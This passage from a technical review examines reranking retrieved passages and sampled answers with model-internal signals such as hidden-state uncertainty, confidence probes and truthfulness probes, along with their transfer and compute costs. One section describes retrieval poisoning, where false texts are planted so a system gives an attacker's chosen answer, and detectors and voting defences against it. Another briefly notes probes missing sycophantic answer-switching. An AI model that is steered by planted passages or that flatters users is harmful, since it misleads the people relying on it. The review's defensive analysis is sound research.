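The measure in step 5 uses the Gram matrix G, a table of the products of every pair of hidden states, Gᵢⱼ = hᵢ · hⱼ. The uncertainty is the determinant

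U = det(G + αI),

where I is the identity matrix and α is a small positive number. The determinant of G is the squared volume of the shape that the hidden states span. If they all point in nearly the same direction, the shape is almost flat and the volume is close to zero. Adding α keeps the result above zero even when some hidden states are identical, and this adjustment is called regularisation.

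For two hidden states of length one, the formula becomes (1 + α)² − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between them. With α = 0.01, it gives 0.02 for identical states, 0.21 for states with a cosine of 0.9, and 1.02 for perpendicular states. Yao and colleagues report negative values, so these are presumably logarithms, and taking logarithms does not change the order.

Comparing hidden states avoids having to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. But the measure depends only on how much the samples agree, so 20 samples with the same wrong answer would look as certain as 20 with the right one.

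In one example, the question is whether the director Alejandro Jodorowsky or Philip Saville lived longer. Without a passage, Llama 2 7B gave Jodorowsky's birth date as 7 July 1929, with an uncertainty of −4.4. The search engine's first result was about a failed film project and left the uncertainty almost unchanged, at −4.37. The second result contained the correct date, 17 February 1929, and lowered the uncertainty to −4.91, so SeaKR selected that passage.

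SeaKR also uses this measure to decide whether to search and to choose between two ways of reaching a final answer. On 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA, which both require combining several facts, the whole system reached F1 scores of 36.0 and 39.7, compared with 30.0 and 34.2 for the best competing system. On Natural Questions, SeaKR scored 35.5, slightly below one competitor and well below another that had been trained on similar questions.

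The next table shows what happened to F1 when Yao and colleagues changed one part of the system, using 500 questions from each dataset.

| Version | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 37.8 | 38.1 | 36.1 |
| First search result instead of reranking | 35.0 | 36.6 | 35.0 |
| Search at every step | 35.7 | 37.6 | 35.8 |
| Entropy of the outputs instead of hidden states | 36.0 | 37.5 | 34.8 |

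Reranking added between 1.1 and 2.8 points. With 500 questions, the smaller gains could be due to chance, although all three comparisons showed a gain. The baseline, BM25's top result, was also weak. A reranker trained for relevance might have helped as much or more, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that better retrieval methods could outperform their reranking step.

In the last row, the entropy of the model's output probabilities, which rises as the outputs become less predictable, replaces the hidden-state measure. This lowered scores by 0.6 to 1.8 points. But the replacement affected all three uses of the measure, so the results don't show how much hidden states help with choosing passages in particular.

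Agreement among sampled answers can also be measured from their text. *CAR* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) samples answers without any passage and then with each passage in turn, and groups them by meaning. A passage moves up if it makes the answers agree more and down if it makes them agree less. Passages with similar effects keep their original order. In the main experiments, this raised NDCG@5 (the same measure for the top five places) by a relative 5.5% on average. The answers improved much less, by 0.43 F1 points on Natural Questions. There is no direct comparison between CAR and SeaKR, so it is unclear whether hidden states add anything to comparing the answers' text.

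### Training a reranker on shifts in confidence

SeaKR samples 60 continuations to choose among three passages. *Rethinking LLM Parametric Knowledge as Post-retrieval Confidence for Dynamic Retrieval and Reranking* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a probe that needs no sampling. The probe reads the middle-layer hidden state just before the first word of the answer and estimates whether the model will answer correctly. Jin and colleagues trained it on 1,000 questions the model had answered correctly and 1,000 it had got wrong.

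A probe in this position gives all sampled answers the same score, but it can rank passages, since each one changes the prompt and therefore the hidden state. For a question Q and a passage C, the confidence shift is

Inc(Q, C) = Conf(Q + C) − Conf(Q).

The second term is the same for every passage, so it doesn't affect their order. It only determines whether a passage counts as helpful (a positive shift) or harmful (a negative one).

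Jin and colleagues used the probe to label up to five helpful and five harmful passages for each of 7,622 questions, and then trained an ordinary text reranker with 568 million parameters to put the helpful ones first. The trained reranker ranks passages for new questions without the probe and reads only text, so it takes no more compute to run than before.

The share of held-out questions with a helpful passage ranked first rose from 86.0% to 91.2%. This is weak evidence of the passages' quality, because the same probe decided which ones were helpful. The accuracy of the final answers is better evidence. The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions answered correctly when the model reads the top one or top three passages.

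| Reranker | Llama 3 8B, top 1 | Llama 3 8B, top 3 | Qwen2.5 7B, top 1 | Qwen2.5 7B, top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.5 | 62.2 | 64.2 | 69.7 |
| After training on confidence shifts | 62.6 | 66.9 | 63.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-Reranker, 8 billion parameters | 55.2 | 68.8 | 56.3 | 68.8 |

The training labels came from Llama 3, and only Llama 3 clearly improved. A reranker that had learned to recognise generally better passages should have helped Qwen2.5 too, although Qwen2.5 started from a higher score and had less room to improve. With three passages, an ordinary reranker about 14 times larger helped Llama 3 more than the confidence training did, but it did much worse with one passage.

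The experiment also lacks an important comparison with training on the ordinary relevance labels from Natural Questions, which might have worked equally well. The training questions came from that dataset, which also showed the largest gain. On HotpotQA, which supplied no training data, Llama 3 gained 1.4 points with one passage and 0.8 with three.

### When certainty favours the wrong passage

Neither SeaKR nor the confidence probe measures whether a passage is true. If a model already tends towards a wrong answer, a passage that repeats the mistake can raise its confidence, and a correct passage can lower it.

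Suppose a model answers the City of Culture question 20 times without a passage and says York 14 times and Glasgow six times. The search engine then finds one page that wrongly names York and another that correctly names Glasgow. For simplicity, assume that all York answers end in one hidden state, all Glasgow answers end in another, and the two states are perpendicular and have length one. The determinant is then (Y + α)(G + α)α¹⁸, where Y and G are the numbers of York and Glasgow answers. The table leaves out α¹⁸ because it is the same in every case. The counts are invented, and α is again 0.01.

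| Passage in the prompt | York | Glasgow | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 6 | 84.2 |
| Wrongly names York | 20 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Correctly names Glasgow | 8 | 12 | 96.2 |

SeaKR would choose the page that names York. It would rank the correct page last because that page split the model's samples more evenly, even though it changed the most common answer from wrong to right.

This only happens if the model keeps giving its wrong answer despite the correct page. If it had given the correct answer all 20 times with that page, both pages would have scored 0.2. In the Jodorowsky example, the model first gave a wrong date, and the passage with the right date lowered the uncertainty. A correcting passage can therefore rank first, at least when the model doesn't strongly favor its wrong answer and no other passage repeats it.

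Preferring passages that agree with the model is also sometimes the right policy. Yao and colleagues argue that a passage that contradicts the model's knowledge can make its answers worse. This will happen if the model is right and the passage is wrong. Whether the preference helps depends on how often the model is right when the two conflict. Xi and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B was nearly always wrong on SimpleQA Verified, so agreement with the model would be a poor guide there.

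When retrieval depends on uncertainty, a model that is confidently wrong may never receive a passage that could correct it. SeaKR searches only when the uncertainty is above a threshold, and Jin and colleagues describe a similar option that skips retrieval when the probe's confidence is high. Skipping retrieval for about 17% of questions lowered accuracy on Natural Questions only from 66.9% to 66.1%, but the loss falls on questions where the model is confidently wrong.

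CAR has a similar threshold but handles these cases more cautiously. If the model's answers already agree without a passage, CAR leaves the original order unchanged, so a passage keeps its place even if it contradicts a false answer the model gives consistently.

Attention scores differ because a model can attend strongly to a passage that contradicts a claim. For the false FEVER claim that Krzysztof Kieślowski directed *Night of the Living Dead*, BM25 and RankGPT both ranked a passage about one of Kieślowski's films first. ICR's top passage was the article about *Night of the Living Dead*, which names George A. Romero as the director. ICR with Llama-3.1 8B scored 26 points higher than RankGPT on claims that the evidence contradicts and 9 points higher on claims that it supports.

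This makes attention well suited to finding evidence for and against a claim, but it doesn't show that attention ranks true passages above false ones. The relevant passages in FEVER come from Wikipedia and are presumably nearly all accurate, so methods never have to choose between a true passage and a false one. A page that wrongly credited Kieślowski with the film would also be highly relevant to the claim.

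### Can activations reveal planted falsehoods?

Research on poisoning attacks comes closest to a test of truth. In these attacks, someone adds false texts to a document collection so that a system will retrieve them and give a chosen wrong answer, such as Fuji for the world's highest mountain. In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) trained a detector to recognise when this has happened.

The detector takes the activations from all layers at the last token of a prompt containing the question and five retrieved texts. A neural network converts these activations into a shorter vector, and the detector gives the case the label of the most similar of 100 labelled examples. Tan and colleagues trained the network on cases where the model gave correct answers based on accurate texts and cases where it gave the attacker's chosen answers based on planted texts.

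On Natural Questions, the detector caught 98.2% to 99.4% of poisoned responses across five models and wrongly flagged 0.6% to 1.9% of correct ones. On HotpotQA, it caught 97.0% to 98.5% of poisoned responses. The models are all old now, and they range from GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, to Llama 2 13B.

These results don't show that the detector can rank passages. It gives one verdict on the response, using a prompt that contains all five texts, so it can't identify which one is false. It could in principle score passages if each had its own prompt, as in SeaKR, but the published tests cover whole responses.

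It is also uncertain whether the detector recognises falsehood. The attack methods generate texts designed to resemble the question and push the model towards one answer, and such texts may leave a distinctive pattern in the activations whether or not they are true. A useful control would be to generate true texts in the same way and check whether the detector flags them. The two training classes also leave out the cases that matter most for ordinary retrieval, such as an honest mistake on a web page or a planted text that doesn't change the model's answer.

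### Evidence from outside the model

A system can also judge passages by evidence that doesn't depend on what the model learned in training, for example by comparing the passages with each other. Tan and colleagues mention RobustRAG, a defence that derives answers from the retrieved passages and combines those answers by voting, so that a few false passages can't decide the result. This fails if most of the retrieved passages are false, which an attacker can try to bring about by planting several.

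Another option is to give more weight to sources with better records. If a question has two possible answers and the sources make independent errors, the best weight for a source that is right with probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). A reference work that is right 95% of the time then has a weight of 2.94, while three websites that are each right 70% of the time have a combined weight of 2.54. The reference work's answer should therefore be chosen even if all three websites give the other answer, although a simple vote would choose theirs.

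In practice, the sources' accuracy has to be estimated, and their errors are rarely independent because websites copy from each other. Reputation can also mislead, as when attackers publish false texts on open platforms such as Wikipedia, a case Tan and colleagues consider. The platform's good reputation would make those texts seem more reliable.

A probe for truth could add information that these methods lack, because a model is trained on far more text than a search returns. The probe might flag a wrong passage even if every other retrieved passage repeats the error. But it would tend to reproduce errors the model learned in training, and outside corrections are most valuable for those errors.

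There is hardly any direct evidence on whether such a probe would rank passages better. A brief search of papers posted since June 2025 found no experiment that reranks retrieved passages with a truthfulness probe, though a longer search might find one. The attention experiments measure relevance, Yao and colleagues and Jin and colleagues measure certainty or expected success, and Tan and colleagues' detector judges responses rather than passages. Jia and colleagues trained their passage selector partly with a truthfulness score, but that score applied to the final answer.

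A direct test would need pairs of passages that are equally relevant and similar in style, one true and one false. The questions should include some that the model answers correctly without retrieved passages, some to which it consistently gives the same wrong answer, and some on which its answers vary. Researchers could measure how often the probe ranks the true passage first in each group, and whether it does better than attention, output probabilities or agreement between sources. The results for the consistently wrong answers would matter most, because a probe that only tracks whether a passage agrees with the model's own answer would do well on the first group and worse than chance on the second.

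## Do the scores hold up on new topics, formats and models?

A deployed reranker may face four kinds of change. The subject may change, for instance from quiz questions to law. The task format may change, for instance from short answers to document summaries. A different model may have written the text. Or the reranker may have to read a different model's activations, in which case the hidden states themselves are new. Many experiments change two of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which change caused a failure.

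### New subject matter

Each layer of a model contains attention heads and a feed-forward network, and each neuron in that network produces one number per token. Earlier work found that fewer than 0.1% of these neurons are enough to predict whether a model will get a trivia question wrong. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether such neurons also predict errors in other domains. They took 1,000 questions from each of six domains (trivia, case law, financial news, school science, moral judgement and code security) and, for each domain, trained a classifier that uses only a few neurons. The classifiers' AUROC, averaged over five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, was 0.783 on the domain they were trained on and 0.563 on the others.

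Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different domains involve different neurons, but the format changed along with the topic. The models had to name something in the trivia questions, label the sentiment of financial sentences and judge whether code was vulnerable. In a labelling task, a classifier might predict errors by recognising the kind of sentence that the model usually mislabels, which would not help it predict errors in law. The choice of neurons also varied between training runs that differed only in their random seed. On average, only 47% of the neurons selected by either of two runs were selected by both, so some of the difference between domains is probably noise.

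Probes do much better on new topics when the format stays the same. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) used short true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. With Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe trained on any one kind had an AUROC above 0.95 on that kind and worked well on the other four.

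The same probes almost completely failed to detect sycophancy, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In this test, the model answered a science question, then saw it again with a note in which the user claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. The probe had to distinguish cases where the model switched to the user's answer from those where it kept its own. A reranker fitted on neutral questions might likewise fail to mark down an answer that merely agrees with the user.

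A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, so a shared direction exists, even though training on one domain may not find it. This doesn't show that the direction would work in a domain left out of training.

Ying and colleagues also found a measure that predicts almost perfectly how well a probe transfers (R² = 0.98). For two probes with weights w_A and w_B, it is

(w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)],

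where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. The finding therefore amounts to saying that a probe works in a new domain if it agrees with a probe trained there. Since training that second probe takes labels from the new domain, the measure can't replace a test.

Thresholds transfer less well than rankings, which is a problem for abstention but not for reranking. *HalluScan* (2026) tuned thresholds for six detection methods in one domain and applied them in others. In the scientific domain, 93% of the answers were wrong, compared with 2.5% in the common-sense domain. The paper measured F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that get flagged. Thresholds from domains with many errors had an F1 of only 0.06 on the common-sense answers,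 and flagging every answer would have scored 0.05.

### From simple statements to sampled answers

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, changed the format as well as the topic by training probes on simple statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and testing them on questions with answers. As a check, they trained probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. On statements about animals, those probes had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the original model, so the probes weren't creating the signal themselves.

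With Llama-3.1-8B, the probes also worked on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. This test is relevant to reranking because each question came with one right and one wrong answer, so a probe could not do well just by recognising hard questions. The statement probes generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. Putting false examples in the prompt made almost no difference.

Bao and colleagues then used a probe to filter answers. They sampled 20 answers to each TriviaQA question and kept those that the probe scored as more likely true than false. The filter kept 80.26% of all the answers and raised the share that were right from 55.29% to 64.06%. It therefore kept about 93% of the right answers and removed about 35% of the wrong ones.

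That is a useful filter, but it may not be choosing between answers to the same question. The percentages would have been the same if it had discarded every answer to the hardest fifth of the questions and the model had been right on about 20% of those answers. Bao and colleagues report accuracy over all answers pooled, and they don't compare the filter with a majority vote, which the 20 samples would have allowed.

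### Detecting the task instead of the error

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) give the clearest example of a misleading pooled score in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. They studied ReDeEP, a detector that combines a model's attention to the supplied passages with a measure of how much its feed-forward networks change the prediction. With Llama 3 8B, ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.62 on the Dolly dataset when the researchers tuned its settings on Dolly, but it fell to chance when they tuned them on RAGTruth.

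They then looked at RAGTruth's three tasks separately. The table shows results for answers by Llama 2 7B.

| Task | Answers with unsupported claims | ReDeEP's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Turning structured data into text | 86% | 0.40 |
| Question answering | 52% | 0.64 |
| Summarisation | 46% | 0.58 |
| All three pooled | – | 0.73 |

The pooled figure is higher than any of the three it combines. Most data-to-text answers contain errors, so a detector can do well just by recognising the task, much as it can by recognising difficult questions. A rule that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else has an AUROC of 0.71. The task is easy to recognise because its prompts contain data in a distinctive format, and a linear probe on the hidden states identified them perfectly.

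Ordinary linear probes transferred no better. One probe scored 0.80 on RAGTruth as a whole but only 0.51 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Transfer between RAGTruth's own tasks was also close to chance, but this is weak evidence of poor transfer because the same kind of probe reached only 0.56 to 0.60 on the task it was trained on.

A change of language seems less damaging for some models. *CrossHallu* (2026) tested transfer between English and Arabic in six models and found it feasible in some, including Phi4-mini and Ministral. Hidden states transferred better than attention features or output probabilities.

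### How much of the apparent detection comes from the benchmark?

A detector can also score well because the benchmark's right and wrong answers differ in style. *The Truth Stays in the Family* prints two examples from HaluEval, a popular dataset of right and invented answers. The right answer to one question is just a name, "Isla Fisher", while the wrong answer to another is a full sentence about where a mountain is. A detector could separate these by length alone.

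*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets. Four of the datasets, including HaluEval, supply ready-made answers, and the prompts contained both the right and the wrong answer. As a control, Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured how similar the answers' wording was, without using a model. This control had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, compared with 0.96 for DRIFT, their own probe, which reads how hidden states change between four upper layers of Llama-3.3-70B. DRIFT's AUROC fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to HaluEval.

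The correction is therefore 0.34 in this case. The paper says that benchmark design inflates AUROC by up to 0.43, but this is the only direct re-run it describes. Some of the 0.34 may instead arise because a model's own mistakes are harder to detect than the wrong answers ChatGPT deliberately invented for HaluEval. The wording control also compares answers with the reference answer, an advantage no detector should have. It shows that the wording differs, but not that DRIFT relied on the difference.

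On HaluBench, whose answers Hussain and Kantarcioglu classify as freely written, DRIFT and a linear version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier both had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.77 for wording. Across 12 models, both averaged 0.88. On TruthfulQA, the better of the two had an AUROC of 0.75, only slightly above the 0.69 for wording.

On RAGTruth, both probes scored slightly below chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on this dataset, although their table lists 0.78 for one method. They call the dataset unsolved for detectors based on activations, but their probes had only 400 training examples, and DRIFT uses about 49,000 numbers per answer.

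### Text written by another model

With more training data, probes can work well on RAGTruth, even on text from models whose activations are unavailable. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) had a separate model, the observer, read the passages, the question and the finished answer. Their probe averages the observer's hidden states over the answer's tokens at a middle layer, compresses the result to 512 numbers and applies a logistic regression. They trained it on 15,090 labelled answers by six models, including GPT-4. With observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the probe achieved AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 on new answers.

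Compressing the hidden states prevents the probe from memorising its examples. Without compression, the probe for the largest observer had an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training data but only 0.80 on new answers. Stronger regularisation worked as well as compression. Preventing memorisation and using a larger training set probably explain most of the gap between these results and those in *PARALLAX*.

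Pooling again inflates the scores slightly. The best observer's AUROC was 0.894 for all answers pooled, but averaged 0.857 when calculated separately for each of the six models. Comparing only answers of similar length gave 0.881.

Rathmayr and colleagues tested the probe on answers from a model whose answers were left out of training. RAGTruth has answers from all six models to every prompt, so they also ran a version in which no test prompt appeared in training. In both versions, AUROC changed by less than 0.005 on average, and they estimate that the true loss is at most about 0.02. All six models date from 2023, so answers from a much newer model might differ more from the training data.

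Changing the dataset affected the probes' scores more than changing the model that wrote the text. On HaluEval, the probes had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 for dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries. The high scores for question answering may partly reflect HaluEval's style. Longer RAGTruth answers are more likely to contain an unsupported claim, and if HaluEval's wrong answers tend to be full sentences, rating short answers as more truthful would raise a probe's scores on both datasets.

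These probes measure faithfulness to passages, so the observer doesn't need to have learned the facts. Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes without passages, on whether answers were correct. Those probes reached only 0.64 to 0.72 on RAGTruth despite having far more examples, although they also differed in other ways. RAGTruth has six answers per prompt, which would also allow a ranking test, but the paper doesn't report one. The probe could do well on such a test by detecting GPT-4's style, since GPT-4's answers had the fewest errors, so a cleaner test would use several answers from one model.

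### Another model's activations

Moving a probe to a different model's hidden states is the hardest kind of transfer. The 17th number in Llama's hidden state has no particular relation to the 17th number in Qwen's, so a probe's weights are meaningless in the new model. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this with eight models from three families, by training four existing kinds of probe on two families and testing them on the third. Their average AUROCs were between 0.49 and 0.52.

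CHORD looks for patterns in how parts of the hidden states relate to each other:

1. It stretches every model's hidden states to a common length by inserting zeros.
2. It cuts them into blocks, each labelled by its layer, token and position.
3. A small network compares all pairs of blocks, using their similarity and how far apart they are.
4. During training, the system repeatedly sets one model aside and favours changes that also help on that model.

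CHORD's AUROC, averaged over seven benchmarks, was between 0.79 and 0.83 on the unseen families, compared with 0.71 to 0.74 for the best of six methods that need no training. Removing step 4 lowered CHORD's AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B from 0.83 to 0.76.

It isn't clear why this works so well. In a preliminary experiment, even simple averages of hidden states, weighted by the distances between tokens, reached 0.62 to 0.67 on an unseen model. These averages still use each model's own coordinates, so one would expect them to fail like the ordinary probes. The equations for that experiment also use the same questions for both models. If the experiment did too, a detector could benefit from recognising questions that most models get wrong.

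The comparison also leaves out a simpler option, a linear map between the two models' activations like the one Chuang and colleagues fitted for their attention classifier. Such a map needs no new labels and would be a fairer baseline for CHORD than an unadjusted probe.

Transfer is easier when one model descends from the other. *The Truth Stays in the Family* trained a probe on each attention head and used its accuracy as the head's Truth Score. The scores correlated at 0.77 to 0.98 between base models and versions that developers had adapted to read images. In the Vicuna family, the correlations were still 0.51 to 0.64 when the researchers probed the two models with different datasets. They were only 0.04 to 0.08 between Vicuna-7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B. Related models probably have similar scores because adaptation barely changes the heads' weights. In a separate test, rotating one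 model's probe weights to match the other's raised the correlation between the unrelated models from 0.10 to 0.31.

This could spare developers a new search for useful heads each time they adapt a model. But many of the Truth Scores came from HaluEval, so a head that merely responds to full sentences might score high in both models. The paper used the scores to strengthen the better heads while the model answered, and didn't test them for ranking. On HaluEval, where the model has to tell right answers from invented ones, this raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 28% to 35%, which is still worse than guessing.

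### Why do the results disagree?

Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments changed different things. The scores got only slightly worse on new topics when the statements kept the same form, and on text from a new writer when the same model read it. Most of the failures involved a new task or dataset, or hidden states from an unrelated model.

Nearly all these AUROCs pool answers to different questions, so they can overstate or understate how well a probe reranks answers to the same question. Suppose a probe gives the right answer to a trivia question 0.9 and the wrong one 0.7, and gives the right answer to a legal question 0.4 and the wrong one 0.2. It ranks both pairs correctly, but its overall AUROC is 0.75 because the wrong trivia answer scores higher than the right legal one. If a new format shifts the scores of all the answers to a question by the same amount, the overall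 AUROC may fall even though the ranking of those answers stays the same. A low AUROC on a new dataset therefore doesn't prove that a reranker would fail there.

Another problem is that none of these experiments includes a majority vote as a baseline. Xi and colleagues did include one, and on the three benchmarks they had not used for training, their probe was on the whole no better than the vote.

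### A test that would show transfer

A convincing test would change one thing at a time and measure selection directly:

1. Researchers split the data by question, so that no question has answers in both training and test sets.
2. They hold out a whole domain, such as law, while keeping the format fixed. Separate runs change the format, the writer and the model that the probe reads.
3. They sample perhaps 16 answers per question from one model and put each into the same sentence with the same punctuation, since removing a full stop was enough to ruin the head-norm method. They also compare right and wrong answers of similar length.
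4. They report within-question AUROC and selection accuracy for the probe, a majority vote, a vote weighted by the probe's scores, and a classifier that sees only surface features.

The test also needs enough questions to detect a small gain. Suppose the probe corrects a wrong vote on 5% of questions and overturns a correct one on 3%, a net gain of two percentage points. Researchers would need about 1,560 questions in the held-out domain to have an 80% chance of detecting this gain at the usual 5% significance level.

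### What about larger models?

The experiments in this section use activations from models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the larger models often represent truth more consistently. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B and all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In *PARALLAX*, DRIFT's AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.59 with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma and 0.81 with Qwen2.5-72B, but size made little difference on HaluBench.

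These trends may not continue. Larger models' output probabilities may also reflect more of the information in their hidden states, as Villuri and colleagues found on logic questions, which would leave less for a probe to add. Training after the text-prediction stage can change the hidden states. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, probes trained on ordinary statements detected sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B but only 0.62 in the chat version.

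The strongest current models are mostly closed, so only their developers can run such tests on them. Outsiders could use an observer, but if it is much weaker than the model that wrote the answers, its signals may not distinguish right answers from wrong ones when there is no passage to check them against. Even with passages, Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe had its lowest AUROC, 0.81, on answers from GPT-4, the model that made the fewest errors. Only 42 of GPT-4's 450 answers contained an unsupported claim, so this AUROC is uncertain.

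## What does reranking by internal signals cost?

Scoring a candidate from the model's activations takes very little computation, but producing several candidates can take a lot. A model with 7 billion parameters performs about 14 billion operations per token, because it uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. A linear probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers needs about 8,000 operations, less than a millionth as many.

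If a question has 50 tokens and each answer has 200, one answer takes about 3.5 trillion operations (250 tokens × 14 billion). Sampling 16 answers takes about 45.5 trillion if the model reads the question only once, and scoring all 16 with the probe adds about 130,000. Best-of-16 therefore takes 13 times as much computation as a single answer, and the probe accounts for almost none of it. Scoring adds little computation even when a method reads far more of the model's internal signals. SWIFT applies two lists of about 135,000 weights to every token, which adds roughly 540,000 operations to the 16 billion that an 8-billion-parameter model already performs per token.

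### Reading, listing, sampling and re-reading

The table shows the extra resources that four uses of a score require for a single answer. It assumes the same model, with 32 layers and numbers stored in two bytes each. Each listed option has 20 tokens, and each passage has 200. The row for listed options gives totals because the model doesn't write an answer in that case.

| Use | Forward passes | Generated tokens | Memory | Delay |
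|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score an answer the model is writing anyway | 0 | 0 | 8 kB | a few milliseconds |
| Run the model over five listed options | 5 | 0 | 0.08 GB | one short pass |
| Sample 16 answers instead of one | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1.6 GB | small if the machine is idle |
| Read 20 passages in separate prompts | 20 | 0 | 2.1 GB | one long pass |

A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers. Reading a prompt takes one pass, however long the prompt is, while writing takes one pass for each token. Reading 20 passages therefore causes less delay than writing 16 answers, even though the model processes more tokens for the passages.

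Most of the memory holds vectors that later tokens attend to, about half a megabyte per token in this model. If candidates share the same beginning, the system can compute its vectors once and reuse them, which is called prefix caching. The memory figures above assume prefix caching. For the five options, caching the question cuts the tokens processed from 350 to 150. For the 16 answers, it reduces the total by a smaller share, from 4,000 to 3,250, because most of the tokens belong to the answers. If a probe reads a token in the cached part, the system must save that token's hidden state separately.

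When reranking passages, the saving from caching depends on whether the question or the passages come first in the prompt. If the question comes first, caching it reduces the number of tokens to process from 5,000 to 4,050. If the passages come first, the system can process them before anyone asks a question, leaving only 1,000 question tokens to process. But each cached passage takes up about 105 MB, so a collection of a million would need about 105 terabytes.

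Batching, or processing several candidates together, saves time but doesn't reduce the number of operations. To generate each token, the processor has to fetch all 14 GB of the model's weights from memory, whether it is working on one answer or 16. On an idle machine, generating 16 answers together may therefore take only slightly longer than generating one, though the system must wait for the longest answer to finish. On a busy server, the extra answers take up space in the batch that other users' requests would have filled.

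A model needs about as many operations to read 20 passages separately as to read them all in one prompt. Some passage rankers, such as SeaKR, take a lot of compute because they sample outputs from the model. Attention-based rankers don't need sampling, and CoRe's can also skip the last half of the layers.

A passage ranker may also offset its own compute by shortening the final prompt. *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?* (2026) tested this on long conversations, using a separate decision model to rank the excerpts. With the top three excerpts, the answering model scored within one point of its result with the full conversation, while reading 139 tokens instead of 23,631. Reranking improved on ordinary similarity search by 17.4 points when the system kept three excerpts, but by only 1.5 when it kept 20. The scores didn't come from activations, but the same tradeoff between ranking compute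 and prompt length would apply if they had.

### Measured overheads

A probe adds the least overhead when it runs inside the software that serves the model. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, describes a small network that reads three of the model's layers and scores every token for safety and for the risk of a false claim. With prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,024, adding this network increased the time per token by 0.18% to 0.45%. The increase stayed below 0.5% with up to 32 requests at once.

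Copying activations out of the model can add much more overhead. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, measured this on an H100, a data-centre GPU. The standard PyTorch method, which runs extra code after each part of the model, added 34% to 60% overhead to ordinary generation. Their own tool, which copies the data in the background, added 0.4% to 6.8%. They also tested the open plug-in that *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes for vLLM, a popular program for serving models. The plug-in raised the median wait for the first token from 12–34 milliseconds to 152–252 milliseconds, even at one request per second.

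Saving hidden states also takes a lot of storage. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports about 3 terabytes of stored data, most of it hidden states. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) saved the hidden states of 96 tokens at 32 layers, which took 24 MB per answer, about 3,000 times as much as a single hidden state. Its probes took at most 5.6 milliseconds per answer when run in batches, while Llama 2 7B took 4.3 seconds to write each answer.

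Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) state in *DRIFT* that their detector (a different method from the probe of the same name in *PARALLAX*) needs less than 0.1% of the computation for generating one token. They give no timings, and the figure seems to hold only for their smallest detectors, which have 3 million parameters, or 0.04% as many as a 7-billion-parameter model. Their preferred version is a small transformer with 4 to 30 million parameters that processes every token of the question. For a 20-token question, it needs 1% to 9% of the computation for generating one token, which is still trivial compared with generating a whole answer.

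### One reading instead of many samples

Internal signals save the most computation compared with methods that detect errors by sampling many answers and checking whether they agree. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) applied probes to biographies written by language models. GPT-4o-mini split each biography into single claims and rewrote them as complete sentences. Another model then processed each claim once, and a probe scored the hidden state at the claim's last token.

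With Llama 3.1 405B, the probe's AUROC was 0.758. This was about as good as a method that samples ten more biographies and measures how well they support each claim, and the probe needed about a hundredth of the computation. The probe also worked with a different model from the one that wrote the text. When Llama 3.1 8B processed the larger model's claims, the AUROC was 0.767, and processing text with the smaller model takes about a fiftieth of the operations. Han and colleagues measured error detection rather than reranking, but scoring competing claims this way would take the same amount of computation.

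*When Answers Stray from Questions* (Yao, Feng and Xia, 2026) reports similar savings for short answers. Its probe, QAOD, subtracts the part of the answer's hidden state that points in the same direction as the question's, so the score depends less on the topic. QAOD took 0.0126 seconds per question, compared with 0.64 seconds to write the answer, when run with Qwen3-14B on an A100 (an older data-centre GPU) in batches of 256 questions.

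A version of QAOD that also uses the question's hidden state detected errors better than SINdex, which compares ten sampled answers, in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. But QAOD's probes had been trained on questions from the same dataset they were tested on. When the researchers trained on general questions and tested on medical ones, the best version of QAOD reached AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.78, depending on the model. SINdex, which needs no training, scored 0.73 to 0.81 on the medical questions and did better with every model. Sampling ten answers therefore has a benefit, because it removes the need for labels.

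### Labels, retraining and access

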